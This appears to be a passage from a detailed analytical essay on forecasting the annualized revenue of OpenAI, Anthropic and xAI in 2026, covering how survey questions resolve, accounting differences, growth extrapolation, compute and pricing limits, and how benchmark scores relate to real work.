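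Limiting a question's sources to reputable news outlets would not have prevented this mistake. A judge who used the latest reports on 30 September would have added OpenAI's $70 billion to Anthropic's $65 billion and got $135 billion. By 9 October, the same method would have given $115 billion.

Manifold's question about which company is ahead has a similar weakness, since its rules name acceptable sources but don't specify gross or net revenue. The rules are also unclear about timing. The answer is "yes" if Anthropic is ahead "at any point during 2026", but the judge should use the most recent figures as of 31 December. If Anthropic led in July and OpenAI led in December, a judge could defend either answer.

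### One month multiplied by twelve

The length of the month can affect annualized revenue. If a company sells $100 million worth of services every day, its February sales multiplied by 12 come to $33.6 billion in a non-leap year, and its March sales come to $37.2 billion. Annualized revenue would appear to grow 11% even though daily sales had not changed.

Anthropic's method mostly avoids this. Willison (2026) quotes a description of it from Reuters Breakingviews, which relied on an unnamed source. Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales from customers who pay by usage, multiplies them by 13, and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, so the company in the example would always report $36.4 billion. A judge who multiplied its December sales by 12 would still get $37.2 billion, about 2% more.

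Annualizing revenue from a busy month causes a larger error. FutureSearch's forecast of OpenAI's advertising revenue includes a holiday boost, and multiplying December's revenue by 12 applies that boost to every month. Use of AI at work may also vary over the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions claims that usage drops in the third quarter.

A company can report a large annualized figure without having a year of sales under contract. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company has made long commitments to pay for computing power. Some news reports call the figure "annual recurring revenue", a term that software companies traditionally use for subscriptions. The term can make income seem more stable than it is when much of it depends on usage.

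### What Anthropic now discloses

A company must publish its accounts before selling shares to the US public. Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1* (2026), a registration document filed on 26 October. Forecasters can now compare leaked annualized figures with revenue for whole quarters. Some quarterly figures had also leaked before the filing. For example, Fortune (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion.

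| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Revenue × 4 | Annualized revenue reported around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | $19 billion | $14 billion in February |
| Second | $11.5 billion | $46 billion | over $47 billion in May |
| Third | $16.8 billion | $67 billion | $65 billion by the end of July |

The first two rows fit a company whose sales were rising rapidly. The third is harder to explain. If July's sales were $5.4 billion ($65 billion divided by 12), August and September averaged about $5.7 billion. Either growth slowed sharply after July, or the July figure was too high. You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts in such reports are uncertain, so analysts shouldn't take literally the short-term growth rates calculated from them.

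The third-quarter figure came from Bloomberg, not from the filing. Some people accused Anthropic of hiding a weak quarter, but Mowshowitz thinks 26 days was too little time to prepare full accounts to the required standard. He expected the results in the next amendment.

Quarterly accounts are more reliable than leaks, but they don't give a separate figure for December, the month in question. If sales grow by 10% a month, the fourth quarter's revenue multiplied by four is about 9% less than December's revenue multiplied by 12. The accounts for that quarter also can't be ready until after the survey's deadline, so the judge has to decide how long to wait.

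### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to PitchBook (2026). The three companies in the survey's question sell only AI, but SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet access, so its total revenue is no substitute for xAI's.

Leaving xAI out would make little difference if its revenue were still below $1 billion, because OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion by August. If SpaceX reported xAI's sales together with those of another business, a judge could make a larger mistake by counting the combined figure, which might include billions of dollars unrelated to AI models.

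### How two careful judges could disagree

Suppose a question asks for the three companies' combined annualized revenue in September 2026, and two judges settle it with all the figures now available. Judge A uses each company's usual accounting method and the latest annualized figure. Judge B counts partner sales in full to make the companies comparable, and she uses Anthropic's actual revenue for the quarter rather than a leaked figure from July.

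| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 billion (its usual accounting) | $70 billion (grossed up) |
| Anthropic | $65 billion (July's annualized figure) | $67 billion (third-quarter revenue × 4) |
| xAI | left out | $1 billion (upper limit of an earlier estimate) |
| Total | $115 billion | $138 billion |

Judge B's answer is 20% higher than Judge A's, although neither judge made an arithmetic mistake or used an unreasonable source. A forecaster's 80% interval of $90 billion to $130 billion would contain Judge A's answer but not Judge B's.

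Judge B's method is better for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, but Judge A's is safer for measuring growth since the end of 2025, because the $30.4 billion baseline appears to include OpenAI's revenue without grossing it up. Revenue has grown 3.8-fold from that baseline by Judge A's estimate and 4.5-fold by Judge B's, but much of the additional growth in Judge B's estimate comes from the change in accounting. If the question had specified how to count sales through cloud partners, $20 billion of the $23 billion disagreement would have disappeared.

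## Extending revenue curves

The simplest way to forecast revenue is to multiply the latest figure by an expected growth factor:

revenue in a year's time = revenue now × growth factor

If a company's annualized revenue is $10 billion and a forecaster expects it to triple, the forecast is $30 billion. The forecaster doesn't need to guess a ceiling, because revenue, unlike a test score, doesn't stop at 100%. However, errors in current revenue and the growth multiple compound. If both are 25% too low, the forecast is 44% too low.

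### What went wrong in 2025

The median forecast for the three companies' revenue at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the official answer was $30.4 billion, or 1.9 times as much. That gap is the product of two errors of about equal size. First, the outdated baseline was too low by a factor of 1.36. Second, respondents underestimated growth. Epoch AI found that many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the corrected baseline of $6.4 billion, which is 1.4 times the growth factor implied by the median forecast.

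Cotra had heard that AI revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year, but even fourfold growth from the corrected baseline gives only $25.6 billion. A single growth factor for the total doesn't account for Anthropic growing much faster than OpenAI. Anthropic had about a seventh of the two companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024, and as its share rose, the total grew faster.

Extending each company's revenue separately works better. Epoch AI has since estimated that revenue grew 3.4-fold a year at OpenAI and tenfold a year at Anthropic. Applying those rates to the corrected baselines gives $27.7 billion. Forecasters in January 2025 could not have known the rates so precisely, because Epoch AI's data include 2025.

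Respondents were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. Only 57.7% of the 111 valid 80% intervals contained the answer, the lowest share Epoch AI published for any question. Early in 2025, seven forecasters on Metaculus had almost the same median as the respondents, $15.7 billion. But their upper quartile was $29.8 billion, so they gave nearly a one in four chance that revenue would be as high as it was. The Metaculus estimate later rose to $29.8 billion.

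When a quantity grows by multiplication, it makes sense to build the interval by multiplying and dividing the median by the same factor. Halving and doubling the $16 billion median would have given a range of $8 billion to $32 billion, which contains the answer, whereas adding and subtracting $8 billion would have given a range that stopped too low, at $24 billion.

### A separate line for each company

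Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of each company's revenue, which assumes a constant percentage growth rate. The R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) is 0.99 for OpenAI and 0.98 for Anthropic. When revenue has grown more than a hundredfold, a line with an R² this high can still be wrong by a factor of two in a given month.

Epoch AI also found weak evidence that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to sevenfold a year in July 2025. A line with a bend in that month fitted the data better than a line without one, with a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1. If the slower rate had continued, Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI in December 2026 instead of August.

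Anthropic's growth then sped up. Willison (2026) collected the revenue figures Anthropic announced in the first half of 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives later figures for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The trend lines below start at the end of 2025, with Anthropic's revenue at $9 billion and growing tenfold a year, and OpenAI's at $20 billion and growing 3.4-fold a year.

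| Company and date in 2026 | Trend line | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 February | $12 billion | $14 billion |
| Anthropic, 6 April | $16 billion | over $30 billion |
| Anthropic, mid-May | $21 billion | over $47 billion |
| Anthropic, 31 July | $34 billion | $65 billion |
| Anthropic, 31 October | $61 billion | $81 billion |
| OpenAI, mid-August | $42 billion | $40 billion |
| OpenAI, end of September | $50 billion | almost $50 billion |
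| OpenAI, end of November | $61 billion | about $50 billion |

Anthropic's revenue was more than double the trend line in May but only about a third above it at the end of October. It grew at an annual rate of about 30-fold until July and about 2.4-fold over the next three months. The trend line assumes tenfold annual growth, which matches neither period, but it may still be close to actual revenue at the end of the year, when it reaches $90 billion. OpenAI's revenue stayed almost exactly on its trend line until September and then stopped growing.

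Anthropic also overtook OpenAI earlier than either projection implied. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Different accounting can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's grossed-up September figure was 40% above its usual one, and adding 40% to its second-quarter revenue gives only $9.4 billion.

### Tying revenue to capability

The AI Futures Project's forecasters relate revenue to capability instead of the date. In their data, the annualized revenue of the leading AI company has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

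R = R0 × 10^(ΔECI / 15)

R0 is the starting revenue and ΔECI is the number of index points gained since the start. In a year when the index rises by 15 points, the exponent is 1 and revenue grows tenfold, for example from $9 billion to $90 billion. If the index rises by 10 points, revenue grows 4.6-fold, and if it rises by 20 points, revenue grows 22-fold.

The advantage of this method over fitting a line to dates is that the revenue forecast changes with the outlook for AI progress. The formula predicts less revenue if a shortage of data centres slows the index, and more if AI systems speed up AI research.

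The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the formula implies that revenue grows tenfold a year, but the forecasters assume only five- to sevenfold growth for the leading company. They expect Anthropic's growth to slow soon, even though it has been roughly tenfold a year for several years. If the index keeps rising 15 points a year, then at their lower growth rate a tenfold rise in revenue takes 18 to 21 points instead of 15.

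The formula leaves out other causes of growth, such as a company's profit margin and the share of its computing power that it uses to serve customers. A company that raises that share from a quarter to a half can double its sales without a better model, but it can't raise the share past 100%. If past growth includes such gains, the formula overstates the effect of capability. The forecasters also acknowledge that revenue may not be an exponential function of the index.

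The historical fit between revenue and the index is weaker evidence than it looks. Both have risen fairly steadily, and any two series that do so will match well on a logarithmic chart, whether or not one causes the other.

How well the formula fits 2026 depends on whose revenue is measured. The best ECI score rose from 154 in January to 169 by the end of October, which implies tenfold revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold, from $9 billion to $81 billion. But OpenAI was the larger company at the start of the year, so the leading company's revenue grew only about fourfold, from $20 billion to $81 billion. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best score by five points, which would more than double revenue under the formula. Customers need time to adopt a new model, so the formula is better suited to whole years than to single months.

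### Forecasts for December 2026

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' combined annualized revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. She described the median as about a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the 2025 total. If she meant fivefold growth, the median should have been about $150 billion.

Her forecast falls in the middle of what simple extrapolation gives. The other forecasts in this table apply different growth rates to revenue at the end of 2025:

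| Basis of the forecast | Combined revenue at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Growth the companies reportedly projected (OpenAI 2.2-fold, Anthropic fourfold) | $80 billion |
| Threefold growth in the total | $91 billion |
| Cotra's median | $110 billion |
| OpenAI 3.4-fold, Anthropic sevenfold | $131 billion |
| Growth in the total as fast as in 2025 (about 4.8-fold) | about $145 billion |
| OpenAI 3.4-fold, Anthropic tenfold | $158 billion |

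Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The combined $131 billion is 4.3 times the 2025 total and 19% above Cotra's median, but well inside the range between her percentiles. The Anthropic figure is already more than a month old.

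The interim total equals the forecast that assumes sevenfold growth for Anthropic, but only because that forecast was $18 billion too high for OpenAI and $18 billion too low for Anthropic. This match was lucky, so it is little evidence of how well the method will work next year.

xAI is harder to include because it is now part of SpaceX. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) covers the division's third quarter, in which revenue rose to an annual rate of about $30 billion. But Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the growth to computing leases, the purchase of the coding tool Cursor and reported deals with Anthropic and Google, as well as to xAI's Grok models. Adding the whole division would raise the total to $161 billion. It would also probably count some money twice, once when customers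 pay Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing power.

### How well companies predict their own revenue

Companies' own projections for 2026 were no more accurate than outsiders', even though companies know their sales and contracts better. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2-fold and Anthropic for fourfold or less. Applied to annualized revenue, those rates give $44 billion for OpenAI and $36 billion for Anthropic by the end of the year. OpenAI passed its figure by September and Anthropic by May.

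The reports may have meant revenue for the calendar year, but Anthropic's projection was too low on that measure too. The company's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025.

Projections over a few months were closer. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion in second-quarter revenue and told investors that its annualized revenue would exceed $50 billion by the end of July. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, and annualized revenue was $65 billion. The quarterly projection was only 6% too low, probably because much of the quarter had already passed.

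OpenAI recently made the opposite mistake. Forlini reports that its revenue at the end of November was about 20% below internal expectations, so the company must have expected roughly $62 billion. Growth of 3.4-fold a year would have produced almost exactly that figure. OpenAI apparently planned for its old trend to continue and missed its target when growth slowed.

For Anthropic, the outside projection was better than the company's own. A company may budget cautiously because it can run short of cash if sales don't cover the spending it has committed to. Epoch AI had no such reason to aim low, but its fitted line didn't account for anything that might slow growth. One year of results from two companies is too little to show which kind of forecast is generally better.

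### One slow quarter and two forecasts

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), projects revenue of either $193 billion or $82 billion for the following year, depending on how the forecaster treats that slowdown.

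A short calculation gives the same two numbers. In the first case, revenue keeps growing by 47% every quarter. In the second, growth keeps slowing at the same rate. The third quarter's growth rate was about a third of the second quarter's, so each later rate is about a third of the previous one, which gives 15%, 5%, 1.6% and 0.5%.

| Quarter | Growth stays at 47% | Growth keeps shrinking |
|---|---|---|
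| Fourth quarter of 2026 | $24.9 billion | $19.5 billion |
| First quarter of 2027 | $36.5 billion | $20.5 billion |
| Second quarter of 2027 | $53.6 billion | $20.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2027 | $78.6 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Total | about $194 billion | about $82 billion |

The pessimistic forecast relies heavily on one change between two quarters. Mowshowitz thinks the change had temporary causes, namely that users disliked several of Anthropic's models and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

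The October figure gives him some support. Ehsan calculates that annualized revenue rose by about 14% that month, from $71 billion to $81 billion. If sales stayed at October's level, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion, slightly more than the pessimistic forecast.

Growth in October was still below the 21% a month needed for revenue to grow tenfold in a year. Growth of 14% a month gives 4.9-fold growth in a year, and 47% a quarter gives 4.6-fold. Both yearly rates are near the bottom of the range that the AI Futures Project's forecasters assumed. October may also have been unusually strong, and Anthropic warns in its filing that growth in its annualized revenue will slow, possibly sharply.

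Metaculus has shown a 55% chance that OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Continuing the two calculations to the end of 2027 gives Anthropic $284 billion or $83 billion for the calendar year, so whether it reaches $100 billion depends on which calculation is closer.

### Computing capacity

An AI company needs computing power for every answer it sells, and it can't always get enough at a good price. Anthropic spent about $5 billion, equal to 29% of its revenue, on short-term computing power in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Nolan quotes the company as saying that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals.

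Anthropic could therefore keep growing, but at a higher cost. Its operating expenses rose by 65% in the quarter, faster than its revenue, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Computing costs were not the only reason, since the loss included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations.

Long-term deals should make computing power cheaper. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments after the first year therefore average about $117 billion a year over that period, 1.7 times the first year's amount.

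Those commitments would not support several years of fivefold growth unless Anthropic earned far more from each dollar of computing power. It can sign more deals, and Mowshowitz expects it will have to, but suppliers need time to build data centres. EconoTimes notes that some agreements oblige Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it, so signing more of them would make a slowdown more expensive.

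Revenue growth also depends on how long investors will cover losses. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that pace the money would last almost three years, but OpenAI has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round.

### Prices and customers' budgets

Revenue is the amount customers use multiplied by the price, so falling prices slow its growth. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With the same usage and no cuts or discounts, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%. The effect was small, though usage might have grown less if prices had stayed higher.

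Falling prices matter more over several years. Zhu estimates that the quality-adjusted price of AI services falls by about half each year. At that rate, fivefold revenue growth in a year requires customers to buy ten times as much service of a given quality. They may do so if lower prices make AI worth using for more tasks. Agents also add to demand, because they use much more computing power than a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

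Anthropic has grown largely by adding big customers. Ehsan reports that the number spending at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to more than 11,900 in 12 months. This 12.5-fold increase is close to the 12.3-fold increase in quarterly revenue over the same period. Two more years of such growth would bring the number of these customers to almost 1.9 million. Long before then, Anthropic would probably need existing customers to spend more.

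Most organizations already use AI, but many can use it for much more of their work. Stanford HAI's yearly review, the *AI Index Report 2026*, found that 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025, but that the use of AI agents was still below 10% in nearly every business function.

However, customers don't always increase their spending. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders blamed OpenAI's flat revenue on customers who had not spent more. OpenAI's sales had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, so a forecaster who extended that rate would have been wrong within two months.

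### Competition

Demand for AI may still have been growing when OpenAI's revenue was flat over October and November. Anthropic's revenue rose by 14% in October. According to Forlini, the Wall Street Journal attributed OpenAI's slowdown partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Google's Neon model was gaining users, and Amazon had released a well-received open model, Ergo.

Competition makes forecasts for a single company less reliable than forecasts for the survey's total. If a customer spends $1 million with Anthropic instead of OpenAI, OpenAI's revenue falls but the total hardly changes. The total may rise if the customer buys through a cloud provider, because Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI doesn't. Spending that moves to Google or Amazon is no longer part of the total.

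For this reason, the whole industry's revenue would be a better measure of demand. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Exponential View, a technology research group, that generative AI was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, after removing double counting. A forecaster could extend industry revenue first and then estimate each company's share, but the public record of industry revenue is much shorter than that of OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue.

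### Money that circulates among AI firms

Some of the money in AI passes between AI companies. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models.

These investments don't count as Anthropic's revenue. If Amazon invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's computers, Amazon's sales rise by $10 billion and Anthropic's don't change. Ehsan's concern therefore applies mainly to the cloud companies, since nobody can tell how much of their demand would exist without their own investments. Anthropic faces a less direct risk. If cloud companies invested less, it might not be able to afford the computing power it needs to grow.

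Money circulating among AI companies can affect a model developer's own revenue when its customers are AI companies too. Suppose a business pays $100 to a start-up that sells a coding tool. The start-up pays Anthropic $60 for the model, and Anthropic pays SpaceX $30 for computing power. Together, the three companies report $190 in revenue, although the business paid only $100. If the start-up sells its tool at a loss, investors may be paying part of the $60.

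Stanford HAI puts private investment in generative AI companies at $170.9 billion in 2025, more than three times the 2024 amount. Some of that money must have paid for other companies' models, but the published accounts don't show how much. Craig Moffett, an analyst quoted by EconoTimes, argues that SpaceX will need customers outside the technology sector to support its spending on AI. SpaceX did not identify its AI customers' industries in its filing, so outsiders can't yet check how many such customers it has.

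### How long could such growth last?

Growth of 3, 5 or 10 times a year has to slow eventually, because revenue would otherwise exceed the output of the whole world. The time left is:

years = ln(target revenue / current revenue) / ln(growth factor)

Suppose world output stays at $120 trillion a year and the companies' combined revenue starts from $131 billion, or about 0.1% of it:

| Share of world output | 3 times a year | 5 times a year | 10 times a year |
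|---|---|---|---|
| 1% ($1.2 trillion) | 2.0 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| 10% ($12 trillion) | 4.1 years | 2.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 100% ($120 trillion) | 6.2 years | 4.2 years | 3.0 years |

The comparison is rough because world output counts only the value each business adds, while revenue also includes what the business pays its suppliers. AI could also make the world economy grow faster. But a world economy twice as large would add only about four months to each time in the tenfold column and eight months to each time in the threefold column. Tenfold growth would therefore have to end within about three years, and probably much sooner.

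A forecaster can build in a gradual slowdown by shrinking the logarithm of the growth factor each year. If revenue grows fivefold in the first year and the logarithm then halves every year, the next three growth factors are 2.2, 1.5 and 1.2. Revenue eventually levels off at 25 times its starting value, or $3.3 trillion. If the logarithm shrinks by 30% a year instead, revenue levels off at about 214 times, or $28 trillion. Both versions predict the same revenue after one year, so an accurate forecast for 2027 would not show which is right.

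World output is also too high a limit to help much with next year's forecast, because even tenfold growth would bring the companies' revenue to only about 1% of it by the end of 2027. Computing capacity and customers' budgets are more likely to determine revenue over that period.

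## What a predicted score says about real work

An AI system could score 85% on a test, as forecast, and still be unable to do the job that the test resembles. Inferring from the score that it can do the job requires separate evidence, and people who agree about future scores often disagree about whether AI systems with those scores could do the job.

For example, when Epoch AI compared the views of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, Lifland's median date for human-level AI was around 2031. Erdil had publicly argued that it was decades away. Epoch AI attributes a crucial part of the difference to how much each man thinks benchmarks reveal about progress toward such AI. Someone who expects scores to rise as fast as Lifland does can still expect a long wait, because benchmarks leave out much of what a job requires. The 2025 results could therefore match both men's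 expectations.

### Does one accurate year support a date of 2030?

As a group, the survey's respondents made benchmark forecasts for 2025 that were about right, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. The AI Futures Project said this would "naively indicate" that the world is roughly on track for 2030. It was right to add "naively", because the group's accuracy supports 2030 only if the respondents who expected human-level AI early also forecast benchmarks better than the others.

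Respondents with later dates had slightly higher average and median scores. Epoch AI's test of the difference between the averages gave a p-value of 0.39. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 39% of surveys. The result gives no reason to prefer the earlier dates, though it doesn't prove that the groups were equally skilled.

Bayes' rule shows how much a forecaster should change their mind:

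new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if 2030 is right / chance of the evidence if a later date is right)

Suppose someone initially gives the early view (2030) a 50% chance. If the year's scores were equally likely under both views, that chance stays at 50%. If the scores were 1.2 times as likely under the early view, it rises to 55%. It would reach 80% only if the scores were four times as likely, and a difference that large should have shown up in the two groups' accuracy.

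Respondents may have had different definitions of human-level AI in mind. The AI Futures Project describes it as better than people at every cognitive task, but according to Epoch AI, the survey's definition appears to include robotics. A system that could do all office work but could not repair a boiler would meet only the first definition. None of the five benchmarks involves physical work, so accurate forecasts of them are especially weak evidence about the second.

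### Why scores can run ahead of usefulness

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark. Naam argues that this biases benchmarks toward clear-cut tasks and away from messy ones. Tasks that a computer can mark are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning, so benchmarks tend to cover the kinds of work that AI systems improve at fastest.

Benchmark tasks also tend to have clear instructions. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's problems give quick feedback and seldom require doing several things at once, whereas an AI company's researchers work with millions of lines of code. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), begins by acknowledging that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". METR rated its tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether a mistake could be irreversible. The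 longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper might score between 9 and 15. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. If that also holds for much messier work, AI will reach a given level of performance later on real work than on tests, but the trend on tests will still be informative.

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a more direct test by giving six leading models 11 tasks from its researchers' own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would get and had one attempt without help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, but no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The strongest models handled coding and data analysis well but had more trouble designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

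Such tests are closer to real work, but their scores are harder to forecast because people have to judge the work and there are few past results to extrapolate from. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes two others. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects from freelancing websites, and people compare the AI's work with a human's. In the Andon Café project, an AI agent owns and runs a real café.

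Reliability can also improve more slowly than the headline score. Princeton's *Provider*, a dashboard page about Google's models, rates consistency separately from accuracy. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, rose from 46.7% to 79.2%, but consistency rose only from 0.70 to 0.75 out of 1. An employer who can't tell which answers are wrong still has to check them all.

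Training aimed at a popular test widens the gap further. Epoch AI calls it "benchmaxxing" when developers put high scores ahead of the abilities the tests are meant to measure. Some respondents in 2025 expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because companies were optimizing for it. A forecast that comes true for that reason is good evidence of companies' priorities, but a software firm can infer little from it about how useful the models would be.

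Leaked questions have a similar effect, as on SWE-bench Verified, but researchers can sometimes check for prior knowledge. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game that has been public for almost a decade, and then its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate does not show greater skill, but the model evidently did not rely only on what it had read about the older game.

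How useful a predicted score is for judging real work depends on why scores on different tests rise together. Epoch AI considers two explanations. Companies may buy training data for one subject after another, in which case a rising index predicts little about a job for which nobody has bought data. Or the scores may reflect a general ability, somewhat like human intelligence, that would carry over to new work. Some evidence supports carry-over. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has not disclosed, and on a test of writing large programs they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But those tasks are still easy to mark, and Epoch AI considers it less clear how well training carries over to work that is hard to check.

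Even a score that measures a real ability doesn't show how much more useful a system has become. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that benchmarks can usually rank two models but can't measure the distance between them. A system that made a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts would already be extremely valuable, and raising that rate to 2% would matter less than reaching 1%. In payroll, a rise from 98% to 99.99% accuracy might let a company stop checking the results. A forecast gain of ten points can therefore mean a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the job.

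### Reviews of benchmark quality

In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, a project that audits benchmarks and publishes verdicts. Of the eight benchmarks in the batch it announced on 23 October, it graded one "Verified" and three "Flawed". The other four lacked enough published information for a verdict. Epoch AI did not choose the eight at random, so the share that pass may be different for benchmarks in general.

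Flaws in a benchmark can make AI look worse than it is, as well as better. τ-bench tests whether an AI agent can handle customers' requests, for example at an airline. According to Princeton, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original airline tasks and 71.8% on a cleaned-up version. A forecaster who knows only that a benchmark is flawed can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down, but should give it less weight as evidence about real work.

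### Extrapolated horizons and data from inside the companies

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that METR's time horizon seems to translate directly into work, and that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large fraction of office workers. Naam tests that reading against data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI.

He converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon, then compares this with each company's internal horizon, the length of task that AI completes there 80% of the time. For matched models, the converted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times as long. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal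 horizons of 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

Some of the largest gap comes from converting index scores to time horizons. Epoch AI notes that the index was closely correlated with the logarithm of METR's horizon before METR's tasks became too easy. Naam therefore has to extend the relationship beyond the range where anyone had checked it. METR's newer tests put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a working week. If its 80% horizon is an eighth of that, a typical ratio for earlier models, it is about five hours, which is far below 26.7 hours but still 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

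OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how the company gets its numbers. An AI classifier examines researchers' sessions with coding agents and judges whether the agent succeeded, using only tasks with a clear outcome. OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It updated the method for a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the new estimates of how often agents succeeded without human intervention:

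| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve like METR's, fitted through the middle of each band, turns these percentages into rough time horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. He also argues that progress on real work is much slower than forecast, but the table supports this only at 80% success. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's tests. The 50% estimate is also safer than the 80% one, because 16 minutes is much shorter than any task in the data.

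OpenAI's figures and METR's measure different things. In METR's tests, nobody interrupts the AI system. At OpenAI, a researcher may step in to save time or change the plan, and the task then doesn't count as unassisted, even if the agent would have finished it alone. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September post involved at least one intervention.

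METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, its contractors, who were new to the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI estimates how long its own researchers would need, a job that METR counts as 40 hours might count as a few hours at OpenAI. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they now delegate harder work, the success rates understate the improvement.

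Some real requests are also impossible. Benchmark designers usually remove tasks that nobody can complete, but a researcher can ask for an analysis of data that is missing or a fix for a fault that lies elsewhere. This is the strongest objection to a comparison at 80% success, because if a fifth of all requests are impossible, even a perfect agent can't complete more than 80% of them. Naam discusses the objection in an addendum.

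OpenAI's percentages show how much difference it could make. Let q be the share of tasks that would fail whatever their length:

observed success = (1 − q) × success on possible tasks

If q is 15%, the October horizons for the possible tasks are 3.5 hours at 50% success and 34 minutes at 80%. In that case, the 80% horizon has doubled since March instead of barely rising. If q is 30%, the horizons are 5.7 hours and 1.3 hours. METR's 40 hours is still seven times as long as 5.7 hours, so impossible tasks alone probably don't explain the gap, but they could together with the difference in human times.

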